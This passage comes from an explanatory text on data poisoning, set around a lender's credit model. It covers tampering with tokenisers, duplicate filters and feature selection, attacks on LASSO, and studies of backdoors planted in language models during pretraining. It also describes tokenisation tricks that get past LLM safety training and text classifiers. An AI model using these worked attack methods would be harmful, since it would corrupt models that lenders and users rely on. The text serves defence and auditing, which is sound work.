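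This attack requires control of the code that feeds rows to the model, which would be hard for an outsider to get but easier for the lender's own engineers or through a compromised library. A hash of the dataset wouldn't detect the attack. The lender should save the random seed and the order in which training actually used the rows, then check that the seed reproduces that order. Whoever runs the training shouldn't choose the seed, because they could try thousands and keep the one that suits them.

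### Tampering with text before training

In a conference talk on the detection study, Quiring (2023) said that several steps in preparing text give attackers similar opportunities, including tokenisation and the removal of stop words, although the study tested only images. Stop words are common words, such as "the", that a script deletes because they usually carry little meaning. If someone adds "not" to the lender's list of stop words, "did not repay" and "did repay" become the same text.

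Tokenisation splits text into units called tokens and numbers each one. In byte-pair encoding, a common method, the software starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the pair that occurs together most often in a body of text into a new token, until it has as many tokens as its designer wants. In a collection of letters about borrowing, "loan" soon becomes a single token, while a rare surname stays in pieces. Someone who fills the collection with a nonsense phrase can use up tokens on it and leave useful words in pieces, which makes those words harder to learn.

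The finished tokeniser is usually a small file stored beside the model. As with the lender's codes for employment status, swapping the numbers for "approved" and "refused" does little harm before training. Swapping them afterwards does a great deal of harm, because the model would then read and write each word as the other. The lender therefore has to protect the tokeniser file as carefully as the model's weights.

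An attacker may not need access to the file. Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (2025), in *Adversarial Tokenization*, split harmful requests into unusual but valid sequences of tokens. Language models still interpreted the requests correctly, and their safety training often failed to stop them from answering. *TokenBreak* (Schulz, Yeung and Evans, 2025) describes adding letters to words, such as changing "instructions" to "finstructions". Some text classifiers then split the word differently and missed the attack, although the text remained intelligible to people and language models. The result depended on the classifier's tokeniser, and classifiers whose tokenisers used a method called Unigram were resistant.

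Both studies tested attacks on trained models. The second also matters for training data, because developers often use text classifiers to choose which documents to train a model on. A misspelling that fools such a classifier could let a bad document into the training set.

### Duplicate removal and quality filters

Suppose the lender trains a language model on customers' letters. A script first removes near-duplicates, so that the model doesn't learn one standard letter by heart. It breaks each letter into short phrases and calculates

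similarity = phrases in both letters / phrases in either letter

If two letters have 100 phrases each and share 60, their similarity is 60/140, or 0.43. With a cut-off of 0.8, the script keeps both, but if someone lowers the cut-off to 0.4, it deletes one. Suppose 300 customers in group B used the same charity's template to complain about a fee. At the lower setting, the script could remove nearly all of their complaints from the training data without changing the stored letters.

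An attacker who can only submit letters can exploit the same rule. A copy that changes 5 phrases out of 100 has a similarity of 95/105, or 0.90, to the original, so the script treats the two as duplicates and, as with the loan rows, may keep the false one because it is newer. For many false letters to survive, the attacker must reword each one enough to bring its similarity below the cut-off. Whether they do any harm depends on how many poisoned documents it takes to affect the model.

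Quality filters remove text that is too short, repetitive or badly written, or that a classifier scores as poor. A seemingly harmless rule that deletes letters under 50 words will remove more letters from people who write little, perhaps because they are using a second language. A tamperer could produce a similar effect by changing the cut-off or relabelling the examples used to train the classifier.

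Filters can remove an entire subject from a model's knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered the training text for models with 6.9 billion parameters to remove material that could help someone make biological weapons. The models had much less knowledge of that subject, did not get noticeably worse at unrelated tasks, and resisted considerable later training meant to restore the knowledge. The researchers did this for safety, but someone who controls a filter could use the same method to remove, say, everything about borrowers' legal rights, and general tests of the model's ability might not reveal it.

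The lender should save every deleted letter with the rule that removed it, and count deletions by rule, month, language and customer group. It should also keep a fixed sample of several hundred letters and run it through the script after every change to the code or settings. If a new version deletes forty sample letters that the old version kept, somebody should read those forty before training begins.

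## Examining feature engineering and feature selection

The lender runs feature selection each month to choose which columns its model may use. An attacker can alter the rows that the selection software reads, so that the unmodified software selects the wrong columns. The attacker can instead change the list of chosen columns or the code that computes those columns.

### Filters, wrappers and embedded methods

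A filter scores each column against the label without training the final model, then keeps the highest-scoring columns. One common score is correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two columns follow a straight line. Another is mutual information, which measures how much knowing a column's value reduces uncertainty about the label, and also detects curved relationships. Filters are fast, but most score each column on its own, so they can keep two columns that carry the same information.

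A wrapper trains the model on different sets of columns and compares the results. Twenty columns have more than a million possible sets, so most wrappers try only some of them. Recursive feature elimination starts with every column, trains a model, drops the least important column, and repeats. Many wrappers score each set on validation rows, so false validation rows can change which columns are selected even if every training row is true.

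An embedded method selects columns as part of training. The best known, LASSO, adds a penalty that pushes many of the model's weights to exactly zero. The selected columns are those with nonzero weights.

### A worked attack on a filter

Suppose a filter reads 10,000 loans and keeps every column whose correlation with repayment is above 0.05 or below −0.05. To keep the arithmetic simple, half of these loans were repaid, and the label is 1 for repaid and −1 for defaulted. Each feature is standardised, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. As long as the means stay at zero, the correlation is

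r = Σ xᵢyᵢ / √(Σ xᵢ² × Σ yᵢ²)

The borrower's account balance has a correlation of 0.10 with repayment, with a numerator of 1,000 and a denominator of 10,000. The attacker adds 100 false loans with balances ten standard deviations from the mean. Fifty are for people with huge balances who defaulted, and 50 are for people with huge overdrafts who repaid. Each false loan subtracts 10 from the numerator, so together they bring it to zero, and the filter drops the balance column.

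The attacker can also use those 100 rows to raise a useless column's correlation with the label. Filling the column with values ten standard deviations from the mean, in the same direction as the label, raises the correlation from 0 to 1,000 / √(20,000 × 10,100), or about 0.07. The filter now keeps this column, so the 100 rows have replaced a useful feature with a useless one.

| What the attacker does | Correlation of account balance | Correlation of the useless column |
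|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.10 | 0 |
| Adds 100 rows, ten standard deviations out | 0 | 0.07 |
| Adds the same 100 rows, but the script clips values at three | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Adds 334 rows, clipped at three | 0 | 0.09 |
| Changes 250 labels, all values within two | 0 | about 0 |

Clipping more than triples the number of rows needed to erase the correlation, because each row can now add only −3. But values at three standard deviations look less suspicious than values at ten.

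An attacker who can edit labels doesn't need extreme values. A repaid loan with a balance two standard deviations above the mean adds 2 to the sum. Marking it as defaulted changes its contribution to −2, which lowers the sum by 4. If the attacker does this to 125 high-balance loans and marks 125 low-balance defaults as repaid, the correlation falls to zero, while the row count and the overall repayment rate stay the same.

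### LASSO, ridge regression and the elastic net

LASSO, ridge regression and the elastic net all look for weights w and a constant b that minimise

(1/n) Σ ½(w·xᵢ + b − yᵢ)² + λ Ω(w)

The first part is the average squared error over n rows. The second is a penalty on large weights, and λ sets its strength. The methods differ only in the penalty:

- LASSO: Ω(w) = Σ |wⱼ|
- Ridge regression: Ω(w) = ½ Σ wⱼ²
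- Elastic net: Ω(w) = ρ Σ |wⱼ| + (1 − ρ) ½ Σ wⱼ², with ρ between 0 and 1

If the features are standardised and uncorrelated with each other, each feature's weight depends only on that feature's correlation with the label. The table uses λ = 0.05 and ρ = 0.5.

| Correlation with the label | LASSO weight | Ridge weight | Elastic net weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.095 | 0.073 |
| 0.07 | 0.020 | 0.067 | 0.044 |
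| 0.02 | 0 | 0.019 | 0 |

LASSO subtracts λ from the correlation and sets the weight to zero if nothing remains. Ridge regression shrinks every weight in proportion and rarely makes one exactly zero, so a lender using it to select features would keep the columns with the largest weights. At this setting, LASSO would keep the useless column whose correlation the attacker raised to 0.07.

### Poisoning an embedded method

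Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015), in *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, attacked all three methods by injecting rows. Their attacker solves a two-level optimisation, in which the attacker's success depends on a second problem that the victim solves. With one false row x_c, whose label the attacker has fixed in advance, the problem is

maximise over x_c: (1/m) Σ ½(w·xⱼ + b − yⱼ)² + λ Ω(w)

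where w and b are the values that the victim's method would learn from the m clean rows plus x_c. The sum covers only the clean rows, because the false row won't be among the cases the model later has to predict. With several false rows, the attack works as follows:

1. Train the victim's method on the clean rows and the current false rows.
2. Calculate how the weights would shift if one false row moved slightly, and how that would change the attacker's score.
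3. Move the row in the direction that raises the score fastest, keeping its values within the permitted range.
4. Do the same for the next false row, and keep cycling through them until the score stops rising.

The second step would be very slow if the attacker had to retrain the model for every possible move. Xiao and colleagues instead derived a set of linear equations that gives the shift directly.

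They tested the attack on software that detects malicious PDF files, using 5,993 malicious files and 5,951 harmless ones. Each feature was the number of times one of 114 keywords appeared in a file, capped at 20 so that an attacker couldn't gain unlimited influence by repeating a keyword. They trained on 300 files, tested on 5,000, and averaged the results over five random samples.

The attacker always knew the features and the selection method. In one version the attacker also had the victim's training files, and in the other the attacker had only a separate sample of 300 files from the same collection. The results were much the same, so keeping the training files secret would have given little protection.

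To measure how far the choice of features had changed, Xiao and colleagues used Kuncheva's consistency index:

I = (rd − k²) / (k(d − k))

Here d is the total number of features, k is the number on each of two lists, and r is the number on both. Identical lists score 1, and lists that overlap only as much as expected by chance score about 0. With 114 features and lists of 30, the overlap expected by chance is about eight features.

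Adding about 15 files to the original 300, less than 5% of the resulting training data, made LASSO's choice of features almost random by this measure. With 75 added files, or 20% of the training data, LASSO's error rose from 2% to 20%. Ridge regression and the elastic net did slightly better. Copying random training files and flipping their labels did far less damage than the optimised attack.

An index near zero means that the original selection is gone, but not that the attacker could have forced a particular list. This is weaker than Xiao and colleagues' conclusion that an attacker can almost arbitrarily control the selection. They describe attacks that aim for a specific result, such as getting a spam filter to ignore words the attacker often uses, but did not test them. They also left open how the ratio of rows to features affects the attack. The lender has 10,000 rows and perhaps 30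 columns, so its selection is probably harder to disrupt than one based on 300 files and 114 keywords.

LASSO is considered robust to random noise. It keeps few features, which makes it less sensitive to chance variation but introduces some systematic error. Poisoned rows, however, all push in a direction the attacker has chosen, so they add to the systematic error. Ridge regression was the most robust to poisoning, which Xiao and colleagues suggest is because it spreads its weights over more features.

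### Choosing the penalty with trusted data

Eight years later, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023), in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, argued that these results were too pessimistic because λ had stayed the same however many rows the attacker poisoned. In their version, the defender picks λ by checking the model against a small set of trusted rows. The attacker can see those rows but can't alter them:

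minimise over λ, maximise over the false rows: error on the trusted rows

The experiments used logistic regression, a linear model that predicts probabilities, on three image tasks, such as telling a handwritten 0 from an 8. Each task had 5,000 training images and 500 or 1,000 trusted ones, and the attacker could replace up to 35% of the training images. The error rose sharply when there was no penalty or when the penalty strength, λ, was chosen before the attack. A very large fixed λ limited the damage but made the model worse when there was no attack. Choosing λ on the trusted images limited the damage without that drawback, and worked about as well with the LASSO penalty as with the ridge penalty.

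This happens because the best λ increases as the attacker adds false rows. In the worked example, a λ of 0.08 would remove the useless column with a correlation of 0.07 and keep a genuine one at 0.10. But no value of λ would bring back the account balance once the attacker reduces its correlation to zero.

The selected features still changed. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues compared the features with the largest weights before and after the attack. The consistency between them fell in every case as poisoning increased, and it fell further without a penalty. A lender that only watches its error rate could miss a large change in the features behind its decisions. The experiments used different models and data from the malware study, so they show that a fixed λ can exaggerate an attack's effect, but not how much it did so in 2015.

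The lender could build a trusted set by checking the repayments on 500 loans against bank statements. Ordinary cross-validation can't replace this set because it repeatedly splits the training table itself, so the attacker's rows end up in both the training and validation parts.

### Editing stored rows to change the selection

Someone inside the lender's store can edit existing rows instead of adding new ones. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of LASSO Based Feature Selection*, Li, Lai and Cui (2020) study an attacker who can do this and can also see all the data and the model. The attacker chooses which weights to raise, which to reduce and which to leave alone to make the attack harder to notice, then looks for the changes to labels and feature values that come closest to that result.

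The attacker's budget limits the size of the changes, not the number of rows changed. A budget of 5 could mean that all the changes add up to at most 5, or that each value may change by up to 5, which allows far more tampering. In a test on artificial data with the first kind of budget, editing feature values got the attacker closer to the goal than editing labels, and editing both worked best.

Li and colleagues also tested a model that predicts the octane rating of petrol from measurements at 401 wavelengths of light. The model explained 97.9% of the variation in the test samples' ratings before the attack, but only 69.4% after the attacker suppressed two important wavelengths and promoted two that LASSO had ignored. This is better evidence than the malware study that an attacker can control which features are selected, because Li and colleagues named their targets in advance. However,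 the dataset had only 60 samples, 48 of them for training, and neighbouring wavelengths were so similar that LASSO had many near-equivalent features to choose from. The result may therefore not apply to a loan table, which has far more rows and fewer interchangeable columns.

### What an attacker gains from seeing the data

*A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* (Deng, Garg and colleagues, 2020) proves that an attacker who sees the training data can succeed where one who doesn't see it fails. The paper compares two attackers who try to change which features LASSO selects. Both know the selection method and the distribution the data comes from, and both can add k false rows of limited size, but only one sees the actual training rows before choosing the false ones.

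The theorem covers any budget k and any two probabilities ε₁ < ε₂ between 0 and 1. For each combination, there is a selection problem in which LASSO normally finds the right features, no attacker without the data wins with probability above ε₁, and some attacker with the data wins with probability at least ε₂.

The proof relies on having many irrelevant features. In any sample, a few of them will by chance correlate with the label almost strongly enough for LASSO to select them, so a few false rows can push one over the threshold. Suppose there are 1,000 irrelevant features and each has a 0.5% chance of being this close. The probability that at least one is this close is about 99%. An attacker who can read the table can find that feature and target it, while an attacker who can't read it has to guess and is right 0.5% of the time. The limit on row size stops the second attacker from pushing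 hard on every feature at once.

The theorem assumes LASSO, independent and normally distributed features, and an attacker who only injects rows. It proves only that such problems exist, not that every dataset is one. In experiments on two medical datasets with thousands of genes and fewer than 200 patients each, even an attacker who saw half the rows couldn't reliably find the most vulnerable feature. On images of handwritten digits, seeing a much smaller share of the rows already helped the attacker.

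This is consistent with the malware study, where a separate sample was nearly as useful to the attacker as the real one. That attacker wanted to cause as many errors as possible and had only 114 features to consider. Deng and colleagues' attacker was looking for one weak feature among thousands, and which feature was weak depended on chance details of the sample. The lender has only 30 columns, so it can't expect much protection from keeping its data secret, and its own analysts can read the table anyway. A hospital selecting among 20,000 genes has a stronger reason to restrict who can read its data as well as who can edit it.

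### Tampering with the feature list and feature code

All the attacks described above rely on changing the data. An employee who can edit the list of features or the code behind them can tamper with the model without adding false rows. The lender's monthly selection run writes the chosen column names to a small file, which the training script reads. Deleting a line from that file removes a feature. Raising the filter's cut-off from 0.05 to 0.12 would remove the account balance without a direct edit to the list.

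Adding a feature can do more harm than removing one. Suppose someone adds the number of reminder letters a lender has sent to each borrower. The lender only sends reminders after a missed payment, so this feature predicts past defaults very well, and the test score improves. But new applicants have never been sent reminders, so the live model treats them all as reliable. Data scientists call this leakage, and it often happens by accident. The better test score makes people less likely to question the change.

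The order of the feature list matters if the software matches weights to columns by position. For example, suppose a model has a weight of 0.6 on income and −0.4 on debt. An applicant with a scaled income of 0.8 and a scaled debt of 0.1 should score 0.44. If someone swaps the two names in the live list, the score becomes −0.26, even though both values and both weights are correct.

Someone could tamper with feature code in a similar way. One feature might count missed payments over the past 12 months. If someone changes the 12 to 1, a borrower who missed three payments last spring appears to have a clean record. A condition in the code could limit the change to one branch or one type of contract. This might harm one group more than another because some features stand in for group membership.

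An auditor can tell these cases apart by rerunning the selection on the saved rows with the approved code, settings and random seed. If the new list differs from the one in use, somebody has changed the list, the code, the settings or the saved rows since the original run. If the lists match, the list follows correctly from the data, but the data may still be false. The auditor should also calculate each feature by hand for a few dozen loans, chosen from every branch and contract type. To catch the reminder letters, the auditor should check that each of these values already existed on the day of the application.

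### Testing stability across samples

A common way to check a feature selection is to repeat it on many random halves of the table and count how often each feature is chosen. This reveals features that were chosen by chance, but it rarely exposes the effect of injected rows, because each half contains about half of them. In the worked example, a typical half has 50 false rows among about 5,000 true ones, so the useless column still has a correlation of about 0.07. It would pass the 0.05 cut-off in nearly every half and look like a stable choice.

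Splitting the table by source or date works better. Suppose the 10,000 loans came in over 20 months, 500 a month, and the attacker added all 100 false rows in a single month. In that month, the correlation is 0.40 for the useless column and −0.38 for the account balance. In the other 19 months, the correlations are about 0 and 0.10. An attacker who adds five rows a month avoids this contrast, but needs access for the whole period.

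### Robust selection

The lender can make its filter less sensitive to extreme values by replacing each value with its rank. A balance ten standard deviations above the mean then counts only as the highest in the table. If the account balance has a rank correlation of 0.10 with repayment, an attacker must inject about 560 rows to erase that correlation, instead of 100. But the filter then also ignores how far apart genuine values are.

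Embedded methods can use a robust form of regression designed to leave out suspicious rows. TRIM, for example, repeatedly trains the model on the rows that fit it best. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* describes false rows, designed to stay close to the true ones, that got past TRIM and similar defences. In some cases the defended model did worse than an undefended one. Most of these defences also require the share of false rows as an input, which the lender wouldn't know. The same paper introduces BayesClean, which doesn't need that figure and rejects rows that are unlikely given the model's uncertainty. It did better than earlier defences when the attack was stealthy and there were many false rows. These tests measured prediction error, so they don't establish whether any of the defences would preserve the right list of features.

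### Attacker-aware selection

Ordinary feature selection favours features that predict well, even if an applicant can easily fake them. *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (2020) proposes a wrapper that also scores each set of features on security, measured by the smallest change to a case that would alter the model's output. For the lender, this would favour an employer-confirmed salary over a job title that the applicant types in. In tests on spam and malicious PDF files, the method made models harder to evade than an ordinary wrapper did.

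*Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (2026) applies a similar idea to a group of models. It scores each feature for importance and for stability when an attacker alters the input, then trains the models on different sets of high-scoring features. Both methods defend against altered applications but not altered training data. If the training rows are false, the accuracy and security scores calculated from them may be wrong.

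Little work from 2025 or 2026 seems to directly address poisoned feature selection. Recent attacks on ridge regression, including the one by Guedes-Ayala and colleagues on categorical features, aim to increase its prediction errors, not to change which features it favours. The closest recent study is probably *On the Impact of Feature Reduction Techniques on Adversarial Attacks*, in which Meymani and Razavi-Far (2026) asked whether ordinary feature selection makes models more robust. They tested five types of model on a malware dataset with more than 11,000 samples and 260 features. The attacks on the training data either flipped labels (5% or 15% of them) or planted a backdoor in 20% of the rows.

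They compared a mutual information filter, recursive feature elimination, permutation importance and principal component analysis. Permutation importance shuffles one column at a time and measures how much worse the model gets. Principal component analysis replaces the columns with a smaller set of combinations of them. Permutation importance was the most consistent and never worsened the effect of poisoning. The mutual information filter also did well overall, but it made random forests, which combine many decision trees, more vulnerable to both kinds of poisoning. For single decision trees and for models that compare a case with its nearest neighbours, feature selection did little to reduce or increase the effect of poisoning.

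These results depend on a measure called the mitigation score:

(clean accuracy − attacked accuracy, before selection) − (clean accuracy − attacked accuracy, after selection)

Suppose an attack cuts a model's accuracy from 95% to 80% when the model uses every feature, and from 85% to 78% after feature selection. The mitigation score is 15 − 7 = 8 points in favour of selection, even though selection makes the model less accurate both with and without an attack. Meymani and Razavi-Far acknowledge that the score measures relative robustness, so a lender should also check the model's accuracy under attack.

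### Human review

With 30 columns, the lender can have a person approve every change to the list. For each feature added or removed, the reviewer should ask where the values come from, whether they existed when the applicant applied, how easily an applicant could fake them, and why they should predict repayment. These questions would keep out the reminder letters and most useless columns. They are less effective against an attacker who promotes a plausible feature, since people can usually think of a reason it might matter. They also don't work for 20,000 genes, because nobody knows what most of them should predict.

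The lender may not need monthly selection. It could approve a fixed list of columns once a year and use ridge regression on all of them. False rows could still distort the weights, but they couldn't remove a column. The lender would still need to protect the list file, but checking one file is much easier than checking 10,000 loans.

### Learned features in deep networks

A deep neural network computes its own features. Each layer turns the numbers from the previous layer into new ones, and the last layers use the results to make a prediction. The lender's payslip model works this way. It therefore has no list of named features for a person to review, but an attacker can still tamper with what it learns.

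*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, traces attacks on learned features to Shafahi and colleagues, who introduced the feature collision attack in 2018. The attacker starts with an ordinary training image b and a target image t that the model should later get wrong, then looks for an altered image p that minimises

‖f(p) − f(t)‖² + β‖p − b‖²

Here f gives the network's learned features, which are the numbers it computes internally. The first term brings p's features close to the target's, the second keeps p looking like b to a person, and β sets the balance between them. For example, an attacker could alter a photograph of a genuine payslip until its features match those of a forged one. The label "genuine" would still look correct, but a model trained on the photograph may then accept the forged payslip because their features are so close.

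The original attack requires access to the victim's network. A later version, the convex polytope attack, surrounds the target with several altered images and needs no such access. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* reports that it succeeded half the time when the attacker poisoned 1% of the training data, but that it took a lot of computing power. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested their own attack on small neural networks and found that poisoning could affect the later layers more. Using a separate penalty for each layer helped limit the damage.

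Many teams download a trained network instead of training these features themselves. They leave most of it unchanged and train only a small final layer on their own data. Anyone who replaces the downloaded file can change every feature at once. The lender can check for this by running a fixed set of payslips through the network and comparing the internal numbers with ones saved earlier. But the check won't detect poisoning that was already in the network when the lender saved those numbers.

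## Measuring the damage to predictions

Altered data harms the lender only if it changes the model's predictions, and many alterations don't. The effect depends on which rows an attacker alters and whether the untouched rows contradict them.

### How altered rows cause errors

A decision boundary separates the cases that get one answer from the cases that get another. Suppose the lender has only 20 loans, ranked by monthly repayment as a share of income, from 1 (lightest burden) to 20 (heaviest). Borrowers 1 to 10 repaid and borrowers 11 to 20 defaulted. The model approves everyone up to some rank and refuses the rest. The training algorithm picks the cut-off that makes the fewest mistakes on the labels it has, which is between 10 and 11 if the labels are correct.

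Now let an attacker change three labels.

| Loans relabelled | Cut-off the model learns | Mistakes on the altered labels | Mistakes on the true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Between 10 and 11 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 6 and 15 | Between 10 and 11 | 3 | 0 |
| 8, 9 and 10 | Between 7 and 8 | 0 | 3 |
| 6, 7 and 8 | Between 5 and 6 | 2 | 5 |

Random changes usually do little damage because they fall far from the boundary, where the true labels around them outnumber them. The average over all 1,140 ways of picking three loans is about 0.75 mistakes, assuming the algorithm breaks ties at random. Relabelling loans 6, 7 and 8 causes five mistakes. The old cut-off would now get three training labels wrong, while a cut-off after loan 5 gets only loans 9 and 10 wrong, so the algorithm moves the cut-off there and misclassifies two borrowers whose records nobody changed. Relabelling loans 8, 9 and 10 does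 less damage but is harder to notice, because the model fits the altered labels perfectly.

This is why careless label flipping takes so many rows, and Cinà and colleagues point out that so many wrong labels may make the victim suspicious. An attacker can flip fewer labels by also altering the features of the flipped rows, but finding the best alterations takes a lot of computing power against modern models.

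A backdoor leaves the boundary roughly where it was and adds an exception. In the earlier example of loans for exactly 7,777, a decision tree can split just below and just above that amount and approve whatever falls between. A linear model has a single weight for the loan amount, so it can't treat 7,777 very differently from 7,778. More generally, Cinà and colleagues argue that a backdoor works only if the model is flexible enough to learn both the ordinary task and the exception.

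An attacker can also target a subpopulation, meaning a kind of case rather than particular individuals. At the lender, this might be self-employed borrowers at one branch. *Fragile Giants* (2024) defines the label-flipping version as lowering accuracy as much as possible on the chosen subpopulation and as little as possible elsewhere. The attack needs no trigger, and *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* argues that this makes it very stealthy, since the model fails on applications that look normal. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) found that subpopulations in Adult, a standard table of US census records, differ greatly in how easily an attacker can damage them. A lender that tests the attack on one kind of borrower therefore can't assume the result holds for others.

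### Dose and effect in logistic regression

Logistic regression, a linear model that predicts probabilities, is common in credit decisions. In *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, Moreira Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026) measured how much injected rows damage it. They tested only injection, using an attacker that adds rows with labels alternating between the two classes and chooses their features to increase the model's loss on the clean training rows as much as possible.

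The experiments used eight datasets of 214 to 4,601 cases, with 30% of each for training and 70% for testing. The attacker's budget was 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of the number of clean training rows. Each result is an average over five random splits.

Besides accuracy, they calculated the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and TN are the numbers of correct "yes" and "no" predictions, and FP and FN are the numbers of wrong ones. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that guesses scores about 0.

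| Task | Accuracy lost at 5% (points) | Accuracy lost at 20% (points) | MCC lost at 5% | MCC lost at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filtering | 26.0 | 26.7 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Classifying colleges | 14.4 | 18.5 | 0.44 | 0.77 |
| Detecting forged banknotes | 13.2 | 28.7 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| Brand choice | 3.5 | 9.3 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Radar signals | 2.7 | 9.9 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| Identifying glass | 1.5 | 17.1 | 0.05 | 0.69 |
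| Breast cancer diagnosis | 1.4 | 9.9 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Stock market direction | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.00 | −0.03 |

The damage from a given share of false data varies between datasets. About 20 false banknote records lowered accuracy by 13 points, while the same share of false biopsy records lowered it by little more than one. The stock market model looks robust only because it was right just 51.2% of the time before the attack, so its accuracy had little room to fall.

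The college data shows why accuracy alone can mislead. About 73% of the colleges belong to one class, so a model that put every college in that class would be right about 73% of the time. At budgets of 15% and above, the poisoned model's MCC was close to zero, meaning it could barely tell the classes apart.

Accuracy can also stop falling while the model keeps getting worse. On the spam data, nearly all of the drop in accuracy occurred at the 5% budget, but the loss on the clean training rows kept rising, from about 908 at 5% to 998 at 20%. The predicted probabilities were getting worse without crossing the 50% threshold that decides the predicted class. A lender that sets interest rates from predicted probabilities would then charge the wrong rates even though the model's accuracy looked steady.

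These figures could be too high or too low for a real attack. The attacker could see all the training data, could inject combinations of features that no real case would have, and faced no defence. The penalty on large weights also stayed fixed, which can exaggerate an attack's effect, as Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argued about the earlier feature selection results. But the method may not find the strongest possible attack. For the breast cancer data at 5%, Moreira Costa and colleagues could not rule out an attack with a loss up to 62% higher than the best they found.

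The figures for adding rows don't apply when someone edits existing rows in the lender's table, since editing 5% of the rows might do more damage than adding 5%.

### Dose and effect in language models

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, added whole poisoned documents to language models' training text. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. In the main comparison, they used about 20 training tokens per parameter, so the largest model got more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens. A model that learned the backdoor would produce gibberish after the trigger.

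They measured success by perplexity, a number that rises as text becomes less predictable. They counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. With 250 poisoned documents, it rose by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 documents the attack failed.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The effect hardly changed, even though the poisoned share was about 22 times smaller for the largest model. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned an existing model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack succeeded, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

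The behaviours were simple, though. The researchers also did not test whether a backdoor planted in the original training would survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether the effects of poisoning survive later training on clean data. They injected documents linking a rare string of characters to a harmful computer command, trained a model with 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, and then trained it further on clean data. In one run, with poison making up 0.1% of the tokens (about 500,000 documents), the final model issued the command on 20.0% of prompts containing the string. With 2,500 documents, it did so on 1.4%.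 A prompt counted if any of 32 attempts produced the command, so the rate per attempt was lower.

So 250 documents are not enough for every attack. Ten times as many barely worked here, probably because the behaviour was more complicated and had to survive more training. Hu and colleagues gave every model the same amount of text, so their experiment can't separate the effect of the number of documents from the effect of their share of the text. The low-dose results are also noisy, since each came from a single run, and a dose of 0.01% worked less well than 0.0005%. Even at the full dose, the average over three runs was 10.5%, about half the result of the run used for comparison.

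In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* paper, Alber, Yang and colleagues studied false medical claims that need no trigger. According to NYU Langone, the hospital where the team works, they corrupted part of the Pile, a widely used collection of training text, with misinformation written by AI. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes the main result, that replacing 1 million of 100 billion tokens (0.001%) with vaccine misinformation, in 2,000 articles, led to a 4.8% increase in harmful content. TechSpot reports that over 7% of answers contained incorrect information at this level of poisoning, and that the poisoned models also gave more harmful answers on medical subjects the attack had not targeted. The 4.8% increase is more useful than the 7% figure because a model trained on clean text also makes some medical mistakes.

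This experiment counts as editing because false text replaced original text in a stored dataset, but it simulates injection, in which somebody plants articles online for a developer to collect. The distinction matters little at this dose, since losing 0.001% of the original text would hardly affect a model.

### When the share misleads

The two 2025 studies lead to different predictions for larger models. Alber and colleagues estimated that attacking a model trained on 2 trillion tokens would take 40,000 articles, but they did not train such a model. That is 20 times as many articles for 20 times as much text, so they assumed that the poisoned share of the text matters. If Souly and colleagues' result applied to misinformation, 2,000 articles might still be enough.

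It may not apply, because clean data contradicts only some false data. Ordinary text almost never contains a backdoor's trigger, so adding more of it is unlikely to make the model unlearn the response. Genuine articles about vaccines, however, contradict false ones, and a larger collection normally has more genuine articles. This explanation is plausible, but neither study tested it directly.

The same contrast appears in the lender's table. In the first example, relabelling 100 repaid loans lowered group B's repayment rate from 60% to 55%. If the group had 200,000 loans instead of 2,000, the rate would fall only to 59.95%. The share of false labels matters here because every genuine repayment counts against them. The number of tampered records matters more if the attacker instead adds 100 repaid loans of exactly 7,777, because a flexible model can learn that exception whether the table holds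 10,000 loans or 1 million, provided that few genuine borrowers ask for that sum.

The poisoned share also depends on which rows are counted. Suppose 100 loans, 1% of the lender's table, have been altered. If they all belong to the 200 self-employed borrowers at one branch, half of the relevant rows are altered, and "1% poisoned" badly understates the danger to those borrowers. An auditor should record the number of altered rows, the number of genuine rows that resemble them, and the size of the whole table.

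### How damage escapes notice

Suppose the lender's model had an error rate of 10% last month on a test set of 1,000 loans, and has 12% this month on a different 1,000. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance, is

√(0.10 × 0.90 / 1,000 + 0.12 × 0.88 / 1,000) ≈ 0.014

The rise of 0.02 is therefore only about 1.4 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 15% of the time. Yet if the rise is real, the lender will make 200 more wrong decisions in every 10,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of this size at the usual 5% significance level, the lender would need about 3,800 loans in each test set.

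Damage to a small subgroup is even harder to see in the overall error rate. If self-employed borrowers at one branch make up 2% of cases and their error rate rises from 20% to 60%, the overall rate rises from 10% to 10.8%. That increase is about 0.6 standard errors when comparing two test sets of 1,000 cases each.

A larger test set won't help if it went through the same tampered path, as in the earlier case of swapped labels. In the 20-loan example, suppose the attacker relabels every borrower ranked 8 to 10 as a defaulter before the lender sets test rows aside. The model scores 100% on the test rows, but the lender refuses reliable applicants.

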